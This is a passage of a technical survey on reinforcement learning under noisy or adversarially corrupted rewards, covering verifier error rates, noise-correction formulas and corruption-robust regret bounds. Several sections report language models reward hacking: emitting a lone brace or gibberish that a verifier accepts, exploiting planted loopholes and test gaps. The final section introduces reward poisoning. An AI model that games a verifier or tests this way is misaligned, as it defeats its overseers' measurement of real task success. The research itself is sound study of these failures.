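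Language models used as verifiers tend to accept too much. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, compared two verifiers on the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4 percent of the answers and wrongly accepted none. A language-model verifier wrongly rejected 16.2 percent and wrongly accepted 33.6 percent. (These are shares of all 500 answers, so ρ0 and ρ1 are higher wherever they aren't zero.)

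There are exceptions. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared 13 model-based verifiers on 168 difficult cases. Some specially trained verifiers agreed with the correct labels less than 90 percent of the time, mainly because they rejected right answers, while a small general-purpose model reached 92 percent. Gupta and Joshi also report a false-positive rate of only 2 percent and a false-negative rate of 39.2 percent for a reward model, a trained network that scores outputs in place of a human judge.

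A false rejection, like the kitchen sensor's reading of 0, mostly slows learning. A false acceptance, like the shower sensor's error, is usually more dangerous.

### Error rates under optimisation

All these rates come from fixed sets of outputs. But training changes the model's outputs to increase reward, so a rate measured beforehand may no longer be accurate.

Huang and colleagues saw this happen after they trained a small language model to verify answers that the rule-based checker had rejected. On a fixed test set, the training raised the share of right answers the verifier recognised from 49 to 62 percent and its precision from 68 to 73 percent. They then used the verifier, together with the rule-based checker, to reward another model. For about 450 iterations, the reward agreed well with GPT-4o's independent judgement. Then the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores fell steeply.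 The second model had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier accepted both.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) isolates the effect in a controlled experiment. Its verifier wrongly accepted any number in an interval around the right answer. The experimenters then halved the interval and placed it entirely on one side of the answer, so the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. Training still drove the false-positive rate close to 1, and the results were worse than with the wider interval, apparently because the one-sided error pushed the model steadily towards overestimates or underestimates. Ranking the two verifiers by their initial false-positive rates would therefore have put the worse one first.

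Searching for errors directly has a similar effect on the measured rate. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that looked for known-wrong fixes that SWE-bench Verified's tests would accept. It found one in a single attempt for 18.4 percent of the sampled tasks, and for 28.5 percent when it could keep trying.

These results are hard to reconcile with fixed error rates. Cai and colleagues assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is right. The average observed reward is then ρ0 for wrong outputs and 1 − ρ1 for right ones, so right outputs still earn more as long as ρ0 + ρ1 is below 1. With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, for example, the averages are 0.1 and 0.8. But if the verifier always accepts an opening brace, the model can earn a reward of 1 every time by writing one. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on content, and treat their two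 rates as effective averages.

A verifier's error rates can also vary with the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the model being checked. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 49 percent of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong responses it caught fell from 68 to 17 percent as the model producing them got stronger.

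False acceptances do not always become more common during training. Gupta and Joshi also report an experiment with incomplete tests for short Python programs, in which false acceptances did not increase over 800 training steps and accuracy on held-out problems was unaffected. The model apparently never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. A fixed rate can be a fair description of such a verifier, but this depends on the model as well as the verifier, because a stronger model might learn to exploit the same gaps.

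### Checks a practitioner can run

The easiest check is to list everything the agent can write to. If this includes the test files, the sensor or the instructions given to a judge, none of the four assumptions can be defended until someone removes that access.

A sample of outputs with trustworthy labels comes next. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) proposes using such a sample to measure three quantities for a verifier before training starts. The reward gap is the average size of the error. The signed gap is the average signed error, which is positive if the verifier scores too high on average. Selection error is the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two outputs with different true rewards, counting a tie in the verifier's scores as half.

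In the house with the broken shower sensor, the reward gap is 0.2, the signed gap is +0.2, and the selection error is 0.4, because the observed reward ranks the shower above a better room in four of the ten pairs. If the shower sensor works and the kitchen sensor reads 0, the three numbers are 0.16, −0.16 and 0.35. The robot loses 0.8 per step in the first house and 0.2 in the second, but the reward gap and selection error are similar in both. Only the signed gap clearly separates them. But the signed gap is an average, so many false rejections can cancel out a few dangerous acceptances, and ρ0 and ρ1 need separate estimates.

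*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which generates test cases to find verifier bugs before training, points out that finding no false acceptances in the generated cases does not rule them out for other outputs. Even if a verifier rejects all 300 wrong outputs in a random sample, this only shows, with 95 percent confidence, that its false acceptance rate is below about 1 percent, and an optimiser may still be able to exploit errors that rare.

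Splitting the labelled sample by format, topic, difficulty and the model that wrote the output tests the fixed-rate assumption. Large differences in error rate between the groups count against it. Judging the same output several times also helps, because the model can learn to exploit a mistake that the verifier makes every time. Rewording outputs without changing their meaning is a rough test of whether errors are abrupt. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which 43 percent of a model's gain in reward disappeared after rewording.

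Deliberately searching for answers that fool a verifier can reveal errors that a random sample misses. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answer, including empty symbols, gibberish and opening lines that claim the answer is correct. One mathematics model used as a judge accepted up to 77.9 percent of the wrong answers of a single kind. A verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning accepted almost none, and its reward stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout a training run.

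Designers can also plant errors to learn whether their model exploits them. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, put loopholes such as a hidden solution file into text games and automatically recorded when a model used one. The 12 models tested did so in an average of 17.2 percent of trajectories (runs of three games each), with individual rates from 8.5 to 28.5 percent. In separate experiments, five models generally used the loopholes more on harder tasks, and forbidding their use reduced the behaviour but did not end it. The rates also varied greatly by type of loophole. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solutions but exploited planted bugs in 28 percent of trajectories, so a low rate on one type is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

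Finally, the labelling has to continue during training, on the model's current outputs. If the number of wrong verdicts keeps rising in proportion to the number of steps, there is no useful limit on false readings. If ρ0 rises, the rates aren't fixed. The reward curve cannot replace these labels. Moya and colleagues paired a single training record with three different accounts of which accepted outputs were correct. All three fitted the record exactly, but correctness rose throughout in two and eventually fell in the third.

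## Random errors: estimating the noise and removing it

If a sensor or verifier errs at random and at known rates, designers can undo the effect of its errors on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted this idea from supervised learning, where training examples often include some wrong labels. Their method replaces each reading with a number chosen so that the errors cancel out over many readings, without trying to identify which readings are wrong. In its basic form, the method assumes that the error rates are the same in every state. This rules out most of the corruption functions that the theorem of Everitt and colleagues allows, so the two results don't conflict.

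### The corrected reward

A *confusion matrix* gives the probability of each observed reward for each true reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, two numbers determine the matrix: the false-positive rate ρ0 and the false-negative rate ρ1. For example, a verifier with ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.3 reports a true reward of 0 as 1 with probability 0.1, and a true reward of 1 as 0 with probability 0.3.

| True reward | Read as 0 | Read as 1 |
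|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Let x0 and x1 be the numbers that will replace readings of 0 and 1. They should average 0 when the true reward is 0, and 1 when it is 1:

(1 − ρ0) x0 + ρ0 x1 = 0

ρ1 x0 + (1 − ρ1) x1 = 1.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)(x1 − x0) = 1. The two numbers must therefore lie 1/(1 − ρ0 − ρ1) apart, and the first equation then fixes x0 at −ρ0/(1 − ρ0 − ρ1). A single formula covers both readings:

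corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1).

For the verifier above, the denominator is 0.6, so a reading of 1 becomes 1.5 and a reading of 0 becomes −0.167. The corrected rewards average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.167 = 1 for right outputs and 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.167 = 0 for wrong ones. These averages equal the true rewards, although no individual corrected reward does.

With more than two reward levels, there is one such equation per level. If K is the confusion matrix, r is the list of true reward levels and x is the list of replacements, the equations are K x = r, and the solution is x = K⁻¹ r, where K⁻¹ is the inverse of K.

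Suppose a robot's work can be worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and the sensor reads the first two levels correctly but reads 1 as 0 six times in ten. Excellent work then gets an average reading of 0.4, so an agent that learns from the raw readings will prefer mediocre work, which gets 0.5. The correction keeps readings of 0 and 0.5 the same but changes a reading of 1 to 2.5, so that excellent work averages 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, its true value. For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each interval as a level. Narrower intervals preserve more detail but require estimating a larger matrix.

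Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with corrected rewards converges to the right values if the matrix is known and has an inverse. The matrix has no inverse if, for example, two different true rewards produce each reading with the same probability.

### Estimating the matrix by majority vote

Designers rarely know the error rates in advance, so Wang and colleagues estimate them during training. The agent stores the reward readings it gets for each state-action pair. Once it has enough, it takes the most common reading for each pair as the true reward and counts how often the readings differ from it.

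Suppose the agent has ten readings for each of three pairs. The first pair has seven 1s, the second has eight 1s, and the third has nine 0s. Majority votes give true rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Of the 20 readings for the first two pairs, five are 0, so the estimate of ρ1 is 0.25. Of the ten readings for the third pair, one is 1, so the estimate of ρ0 is 0.1. The agent then corrects its rewards with these rates, which it updates as more readings arrive.

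The procedure requires the agent to know the possible reward levels and to visit the same state-action pairs repeatedly. The true reward must be the most common reading for each pair. It must also be fixed, because a pair that gives a reward of 1 on 70 percent of visits produces the same readings as a pair that always gives 1 but has a sensor that misses the reward 30 percent of the time.

In most large problems, states don't repeat exactly, so Wang and colleagues grouped similar states together. They used 80 groups for CartPole, a game in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. For Atari video games, they treated 32 consecutive images as one state. In a small artificial problem, they also changed the error rates three times over 70,000 steps. The agent kept only its recent readings, so its estimates of the rates followed the changes.

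### What the experiments found

In CartPole, the true reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200 steps. Wang and colleagues changed a fraction of these rewards to −1. The table gives average scores for Q-learning and for DQN, which uses a neural network instead of Q-learning's lookup table.

| Algorithm | Share misread | Raw readings | Corrected, known rates | Corrected, estimated rates |
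|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.1 | 170.0 | 165.8 | 181.9 |
| Q-learning | 0.3 | 134.9 | 149.3 | 161.1 |
| Q-learning | 0.7 | 56.6 | 177.6 | 172.1 |
| DQN | 0.1 | 187.2 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| DQN | 0.3 | 173.4 | 175.3 | 186.7 |
| DQN | 0.7 | 17.2 | 185.8 | 189.3 |

The average reward reading per step explains most of this pattern. It is 0.8 when 10% of the rewards are misread and 0.4 when 30% are, so the agent still gains by keeping the pole up, and the correction makes a modest difference. At 70% the average is −0.4, so an agent that uses the uncorrected readings maximizes its measured reward by letting the pole fall at once.

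Agents sometimes score higher with estimated noise rates than with known ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the added noise encourages exploration, but they generally trained each agent only three times for these scores, so small differences may be due to chance. The good results with estimated rates are harder to explain when the true noise rate is 0.7. The most common observed reward is then −1, so a majority vote should misidentify the true reward, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how the method avoids this.

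Correction also raised the combined score on five Atari games, which the agents learned with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. At a noise level of 0.3, the score rose by 119.8 percent with known error rates and by 80.8 percent with estimated ones. Carnival alone accounts for about 70 percent of the gain with estimated rates. Phoenix hardly changed, and the score in Seaquest fell from 409 to 262.

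### A network that predicts the readings

*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) removes some of these requirements. Its reward critic is a neural network trained to predict the distribution of readings for a given state, action and next state. Because the network generalises between similar situations, the agent doesn't need many readings of exactly the same one.

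The method divides the reward range into equal intervals and assumes that an error moves a reward up or down by a whole number of intervals. Suppose the intervals are 0.2 wide and the true reward is 0.47, which lies in the third interval. An error of two intervals gives a reading of 0.87. If the critic has learned that readings in this situation fall most often in the third interval, the method moves the reading back by two intervals and recovers 0.47 exactly. Rewards can therefore be continuous. Training penalizes the critic more for predictions that are several intervals off, which helps it detect rare high rewards.

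The basic version still needs the reward range and the number of intervals. The general version estimates both. It trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and compares their prediction errors. With too few intervals, a critic merges distinct readings, which makes them look easier to predict. The prediction error therefore rises as the number of intervals grows, then levels off near the right number. The method estimates this point by a vote among the critics.

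Chen and colleagues report that their methods achieved the highest return, or came within 5 percent of it, in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. These settings had the kind of errors the new methods assume. Under continuous noise that suited the earlier methods, the new and earlier methods performed about equally well. The new methods rely on the true reward being the most common reading.

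### When correction changes anything

With rewards of 0 and 1 and fixed error rates, the average reading is ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) × the true reward. Over an episode of T steps, the average observed return is therefore

T ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) × the true return.

If every episode has the same length, the first term is the same for all policies, so the policy with the highest observed return also has the highest true return as long as ρ0 + ρ1 is below 1. Given enough readings, an agent that maximises observed return will therefore learn the right policy without any correction.

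This argument fails when episodes differ in length. Suppose again that ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.3, and that a robot earns 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. If it reaches the goal in five steps, its average observed return is 4 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 1.1. If it wanders for 20 steps without arriving, the average is 20 × 0.1 = 2, so false positives make wandering look like the better policy. With corrected rewards, the averages are 1 and 0. Correction can also be necessary with three or more reward levels, as with the robot whose excellent work gets lower readings than its mediocre work. It is always necessary when ρ0 + ρ1 is above 1, because the readings then rank outputs in reverse.

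Corrected rewards vary more than true rewards. At ρ0 = ρ1 = 0.45, the corrected readings are 5.5 and −4.5, and an agent needs about 2,500 of them to estimate an average with a standard error of 0.1. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows by at most a factor of order 1/(1 − ρ0 − ρ1)². This expression is about 3 when the rates are 0.1 and 0.3, and 100 when both are 0.45.

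However, the agent needs more readings because of the noise, not the correction. For 0/1 rewards, the correction only shifts and stretches the readings, so it increases the random variation and the difference between right and wrong outputs by the same factor. An agent that uses the raw readings needs just as many to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Averaging the readings reduces the variation but cannot replace the correction where the bias matters. In CartPole with 70% of the rewards misread, Q-learning scored 71 with averaging alone, 172 with correction alone and 182 with both.

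### Correction in language-model training

Three groups have reported gains from noise correction in language models that learn from a verifier. Correction would seem to make little difference there as long as ρ0 + ρ1 is below 1, because the model usually gets one reading per output and varying episode lengths are therefore not a problem.

A majority vote is of little use here, because a model rarely writes the same solution twice, and a rule-based checker would give a repeated solution the same verdict every time. The error rates have to be estimated from labelled examples or with a second verifier.

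Another obstacle is that GRPO, a common training algorithm, can cancel the correction. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of outputs and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes outputs with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If a group of four has readings of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The corrected rewards of 1.5, 1.5, −0.167 and −0.167 give the same scores, so the correction has no effect.

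**Backward and forward correction.** Cai and colleagues avoid this by not dividing by the group's standard deviation. Their *backward correction* takes the corrected reward from the formula above, subtracts the average for the other outputs in the group, and divides by a fixed or slowly changing number. Their *forward correction* needs only ρ1. It gives accepted outputs a weight of ρ1 and rejected outputs ρ1 − 1. With ρ1 = 0.3, these weights are 0.3 and −0.7, so right outputs have an average weight of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. If ρ0 is 0.1, wrong outputs average 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6. On average, training therefore lowers the probability of wrong outputs, and right outputs become more likely only because the probabilities add up to 1.

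The forward weight equals the reading minus a constant, 1 − ρ1. Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the average direction of training, so that direction is right even if the estimate of ρ1 is wrong. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but say the constant matters in practice because training uses small groups and limits the size of each update. In their tests, wrong estimates of ρ1 hardly affected the forward correction, but the backward correction got worse when they overestimated the error rates, because overestimates shrink the denominator and enlarge the updates.

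Cai and colleagues use an appeals mechanism to estimate ρ1, the share of correct outputs that are wrongly rejected. A rule-based checker judges every output, and a small language-model verifier rechecks a random tenth of those it rejects. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 outputs, and the verifier overturns 12 of the 60 rejections it rechecks. This suggests about 120 false rejections among the 600 rejected outputs, so ρ1 is about 120/(120 + 400), or 23 percent. The estimate assumes that the checker makes almost no false acceptances and that the verifier is right.

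They trained four models this way and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
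| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The full method beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. When a model had eight attempts at each problem, the plain checker was slightly better for two of the four models. Accepting successful appeals without the forward correction did worse than the plain checker for three models, perhaps because the second verifier also accepts some wrong answers.

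These runs do not show how much of the gain comes from modelling the noise, because the corrected runs also drop the division by the group's standard deviation. That division can amplify errors on hard problems. If all eight outputs in a group are wrong and the verifier accepts one by mistake, ordinary GRPO gives that output a score of +2.6, whereas with true rewards every score would be 0. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the backward correction gives it only 1.4 before any further scaling. Such errors cancel out over many groups if they are random, but large ones can make training less stable.

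*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) shows that in Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, noise leaves the average direction of the update unchanged but multiplies its size by 1 − ρ0 − ρ1. Training usually also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Noise weakens the reward but not this penalty, so the model settles at a lower success rate than it would with true rewards.

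For Dr. GRPO, the correction divides the scores by 1 − ρ0 − ρ1. For ordinary GRPO, it also estimates how much of the variance in the corrected rewards comes from verifier errors, subtracts that amount, and divides by the square root of the remaining variance.

El Mansouri and colleagues first added artificial errors to correct rewards. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, a small Llama model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 59.8 percent on a set of school mathematics problems without correction and 71.0 percent with it. But the same model reached only 65.7 percent when trained on true rewards, and removing noise should not do better than having none. They suggest that the correction also regularises training, which helps the model generalise. Another possible reason is that dividing by 0.7 strengthens the reward relative to the penalty. A weaker penalty and a higher learning rate would have the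 same effect without any estimate of the noise.

They then used real reward models, whose error rates they measured on a fifth of the training problems. For this measurement, they made wrong answers by changing numbers in right ones, so the measured ρ0 may not apply to a model's own mistakes. With Dr. GRPO, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points in four comparisons on the mathematics problems. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53 percent of wrong answers, it added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another.

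El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the simple correction on ordinary GRPO, which cancels it out, so the updates should be the same as with no correction. With one reward model, the corrected version scored 72.8 percent and the uncorrected version 76.5. With the other, the scores were 73.1 and 72.4. They take this as evidence that the variance adjustment is needed. But if the updates are the same, the 3.7-point difference must come from chance or implementation details. The full method gained 2.7 and 2.8 points in the same experiment, so those gains could also be due to chance.

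**Computer-use agents.** Correcting for noise may help more when error rates differ between groups of tasks, because uncorrected rewards then give less weight to tasks with noisier grading. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) trained agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. A vision-language model judged from the instruction and the final screenshot whether the agent had completed the task. Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux, and set aside a third of them to measure the judge's error rates separately for each operating system.

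Training a separate agent for each operating system with corrected rewards raised the success rate from 8.4 to 20.3 percent on the macOS benchmark, from 33.1 to 44.2 percent on Windows and from 28.3 to 43.2 percent on Linux. The average gain was 12.6 points, 5.1 more than with the raw verdicts. Each agent had only one pair of error rates, so unequal weighting between systems can't explain the extra gain.

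The judge sees only the last screenshot. If an agent closes a document without saving it, the screen may look just as it would after a successful save, and the judge may make the same mistake every time. The next example shows how this affects the correction.

### A state that is always misread

In the five-room house with the broken shower sensor, the robot's readings within each room are always identical, so the majority vote keeps all of them, including the 1 in the shower. The estimated matrix shows no errors, the correction changes nothing, and the robot stays in the shower. The reward critic of Chen and colleagues fails in the same way because it learns to predict a reading of 1 there.

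Knowing the overall error rate doesn't help either. Suppose a verifier accepts a single opening brace, as the one trained by Huang and colleagues did, and judges every other output correctly. If braces make up 1 percent of the model's wrong outputs before training, a careful audit will find a false-positive rate of ρ0 = 0.01 and a false-negative rate of ρ1 = 0. But the false-positive rate is 1 for the brace and 0 for every other wrong output, and a single global matrix cannot represent both. The correction turns a reading of 0 into about −0.01 and leaves a reading of 1 at (1 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01) = 1, so the brace still gets the same reward as a right answer. Measuring ρ0 again later in training doesn't change this. If half of the wrong outputs are braces by then, a reading of 1 still becomes (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1.

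Wang and colleagues note that the designers could use a separate confusion matrix for each state. This works if the errors in every state are random. In the shower, however, the sensor reads 1 whatever the true reward is, so for 0/1 rewards ρ0 is 1, ρ1 is 0 and the denominator is 0. No formula can recover the true reward from a reading that does not depend on it. The formula does work for a sensor that always reverses 0 and 1. Both error rates are then 1, so it correctly turns each reading r into 1 − r. But the designers would have to learn of the reversal from another source, because the majority vote would always be wrong.

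One experiment by Cai and colleagues comes close to this case. The false-negative rate was 5 percent for right answers in some formats and 45 percent in others, and the false-positive rate was 20 percent throughout. A fixed calculation on each output's text determined whether its verdict was wrong, so the same output always got the same verdict, and about a fifth of the possible wrong outputs were always marked right. Training on the raw verdicts lowered the model's average score from 20.3 to 17.6 percent, while training with the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9 percent.

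The corrections probably survived because the misread outputs had no visible feature in common that the model could learn to produce more often, and because right answers were still more likely to pass than wrong ones in every format. A feature such as an opening brace, by contrast, is easy to repeat. Cai and colleagues show that if the verifier's errors depend on features the model can make more or less common, the correction leaves a bias, which grows with the strength of that dependence. In such cases, they recommend also making the verifier harder to exploit or modelling how its reliability varies between outputs.

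## A limited number of false readings: learning that tolerates an adversary

Noise correction assumes that errors follow fixed rates. A separate line of research allows any pattern of errors and limits only their total size. In this model, an adversary can falsify whichever readings do the most damage, as long as the changes add up to no more than a *corruption budget* C over T rounds. Changing a reading from 0.2 to 0.9, for example, uses 0.7 of the budget. A guarantee against the worst pattern also covers accidental errors that stay within the budget.

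Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, extended this model from problems with a single state to reinforcement learning. Each round is an episode, a fresh attempt at the task with a fixed number of steps, and C is the number of corrupted episodes. In a corrupted episode, the adversary can replace the transitions as well as the rewards. Before each episode, the adversary sees the earlier episodes and the policy the agent is about to use, but the agent never learns which episodes were corrupted. Their examples include click fraud in online advertising and patients in a clinical trial who don't follow their prescriptions. Many standard algorithms do most of their exploring early, so an adversary who corrupts C episodes at the start can do lasting damage.

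### Widening the confidence intervals

Many algorithms explore by *optimism*. They add a bonus to each option's average reading and choose the option with the highest total. An option's bonus shrinks as the agent gathers readings from it, so rarely tried options get larger bonuses. A common bonus after t rounds and N visits to the option is √(2 ln t / N).

Suppose the robot in the five-room house picks one room per round. All the sensors work, so the shower reads 0, but an adversary can falsify 100 readings. The adversary makes the kitchen read 0 whenever the robot tries it. The living room always reads 0.6, so the robot returns to the kitchen only while the kitchen's bonus is above about 0.6. In a million rounds, it tries the kitchen about 75 times. The adversary can falsify all of these readings, so the robot spends nearly the whole time in the living room and loses 0.2 per round, or about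 200,000 in total.

The remedy is a larger bonus. If at most C of N readings are false, they can shift the average by at most C/N, so the agent adds C/N to the bonus. Leaving out the ordinary bonus, the kitchen's total after n visits, 100 of them falsified, is

0.8(n − 100)/n + 100/n = 0.8 + 20/n,

which never falls below the true value of 0.8. The living room's total after m visits is 0.6 + 100/m, which falls to 0.8 at m = 500. The robot therefore visits the living room at most about 500 times and loses about 100 there. The other three rooms also cost about 100 each, because the robot loses more per visit in a worse room but gives up on it sooner. The total loss is at most about 400, however long the robot runs. In general, each inferior option costs about C.

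This requires knowing C, or at least an upper limit on it. Lykouris and colleagues avoid this requirement by running about log T learners side by side. Learner number ℓ uses roughly one episode in 2^ℓ. If C is 1,000, the tenth learner uses one episode in 1,024, so its data contain about one corrupted episode on average. It learns slowly, but corruption has little effect on it. The faster learners may choose only among actions that its data have not ruled out.

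### From C√T to √T + C

The regret bound of Lykouris and colleagues grows as (1 + C)√T + C², ignoring constants and the size of the environment. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removed the product of C and √T, but its algorithm takes too much computation to be practical. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) then achieved a bound that grows as √T + C, with an efficient algorithm that doesn't require C as an input.

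The table gives the resulting loss per round for T = 1,000,000, where √T is 1,000. If an adversary alters 1 percent of readings by up to 1 each, C is up to 10,000.

| Regret bound | C = 100 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + C)√T + C², Lykouris and colleagues | 0.11 | above 1, so no guarantee |
| √T + C², *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* | 0.011 | above 1, so no guarantee |
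| √T + C, Wei and colleagues | 0.0011 | 0.011 |

Wei and colleagues also run several learners, each with its own guess at C. A learner with a high guess is robust but explores more than it needs to if there is little corruption, while one with a low guess is efficient but may be misled. Any learner whose guess is high enough has a known limit on its regret. If one learner earns so much less reward than another that its regret must exceed this limit, its guess was too low.

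The average loss of about 0.01 per round leaves out a factor that can be large. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP* that even when C is known, the loss from corruption can grow as C × S × A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. To see why in the case of a single state, suppose one room reads 0.8, four read 0, and the adversary can falsify 1,000 readings. Any of the four might really be worth 1. To rule this out, the robot must try each of them more than 1,000 times, losing about 3,200 in total. If it leaves one out, it may lose 0.2 in every remaining round.

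The five-room house has 25 room-action pairs. With C = 10,000 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, C × S × A is 250,000, or 0.25 per round, compared with 0.01 for C alone. With 100 pairs, it equals T, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. The new bounds show how the loss grows with C, but they don't guarantee that 1 percent corruption reduces the reward by only 1 percent.

Another result from Wu and colleagues seems to contradict √T + C. If the agent doesn't know C and the adversary can wait to see each action, no algorithm can have both regret of order √T when there is no corruption and shrinking regret per round when C is about √T. In the kitchen example, an agent that keeps its regret at order √T without corruption can visit a room that looks clearly worse only about √T times, so the adversary can hide the best room permanently by falsifying about √T readings.

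The two results are compatible because they count corruption differently. In the model of Wei and colleagues, the adversary chooses its corruption before the agent acts, and each round adds to C the largest error in *any* state, whether or not the agent goes there. Hiding the kitchen then adds 0.8 to C every round, so C grows in proportion to T. A designer using the √T + C bound therefore has to count the false readings the agent could have received as well as those it did.

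The guarantee is weaker for larger problems. In linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features, the efficient algorithm of Wei and colleagues has regret of order √((1 + C)T). In the example with C = 10,000, this is a loss of 0.1 per round. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) instead gives less weight to samples for which the model's predictions are more uncertain, but it assumes the reward is known and protects only against corrupted transitions.

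### When each reading is false with probability ε

Instead of a total budget, one can assume that each reading is false with some small probability ε. Unlike in random misreading, an adversary who knows the whole history chooses each false reading, which can be any number. The adversary does not control when false readings occur.

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, first released in September 2025, adapt Q-learning to this model. A fixed exploring policy collects the data, and the algorithm stores all the readings for each state and action. At each step it does the following:

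1. It splits the stored readings for the current state and action into two halves and uses the first half to find cutoffs for extreme values.
2. It averages the readings in the second half that lie between the cutoffs.
3. If the average is implausibly large or small, it replaces it with 0.
4. It uses the result in the Q-learning update in place of the latest reading.

The size of a false reading has little effect on a trimmed average. If 99 readings are about 0.5 and one is −1,000,000, the plain average is about −10,000, but the trimmed average stays near 0.5.

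After T steps, the error in the Q-table is at most a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√T plus a permanent term of order

σ√ε / (λ(1 − γ)).

Here σ bounds the size and spread of the true rewards, γ is the discount factor, and λ is the share of steps that the exploring policy spends on the state-action pair it visits least. Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can avoid an error of order σ√ε/(1 − γ).

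The square root arises because an adversary can imitate rare but genuine rewards. Suppose one option gives a reward of 10 in 1 percent of rounds and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 1. Another option always gives 0, but an adversary replaces 1 percent of its readings with 10. The two options produce identical readings, although their true averages differ by 0.1, the square root of the corrupted fraction, 0.01. The error can be much smaller when the true rewards are more predictable. If they have no random variation, more than half of the readings for each pair will eventually be exactly right, so the median reading will equal the true reward.

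Unlike the lower bound, the first bound has λ in its denominator. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9, σ = 1 and λ = 0.01, the permanent term is 100, ignoring constants. If rewards are at most 1, no return can exceed 10, so the bound is useless. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, July 2026) removes λ from this term, reducing it to 1 in this example. Its algorithm collects a large batch of readings before each update, and makes only about 280 updates in a million steps when γ = 0.9. It also tolerates false reports of the next state. If these occur with probability ε′, the permanent error is of the order of the larger of σ√ε/(1 − γ) and σε′/(1 − γ)².

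The error in the averages for next states depends on ε′ instead of its square root because the algorithm can limit those averages to a known range. If rewards are known to lie between 0 and 1, clipping every reading to that range likewise keeps the permanent error in each average to about ε, which is 0.01 in this example instead of 0.1.

Maity and Mitra tested the batch version on a simulated grid with 100 states and 40 actions, where false rewards were −1,000,000. Ordinary Q-learning went badly wrong even when 0.1 to 1 percent of readings were false, while the new algorithm settled near the right values. Such extreme rewards are a good test of the theory, but they are easy to trim. A false reading of 1 in a shower is harder to detect because 1 is a possible reward there. Some simulations also used ε = 0.2, although the trimming rule as written needs ε below about 0.08.

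### When a small budget is enough for an attacker

The guarantees so far concern agents designed to resist corruption. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, April 2026) considers an attacker who wants a standard agent to learn a *target policy*. The attacker knows the environment and sees each action before altering its reward. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the target policy in nearly all episodes while the total size of the alterations, divided by the number of episodes, shrinks to zero.

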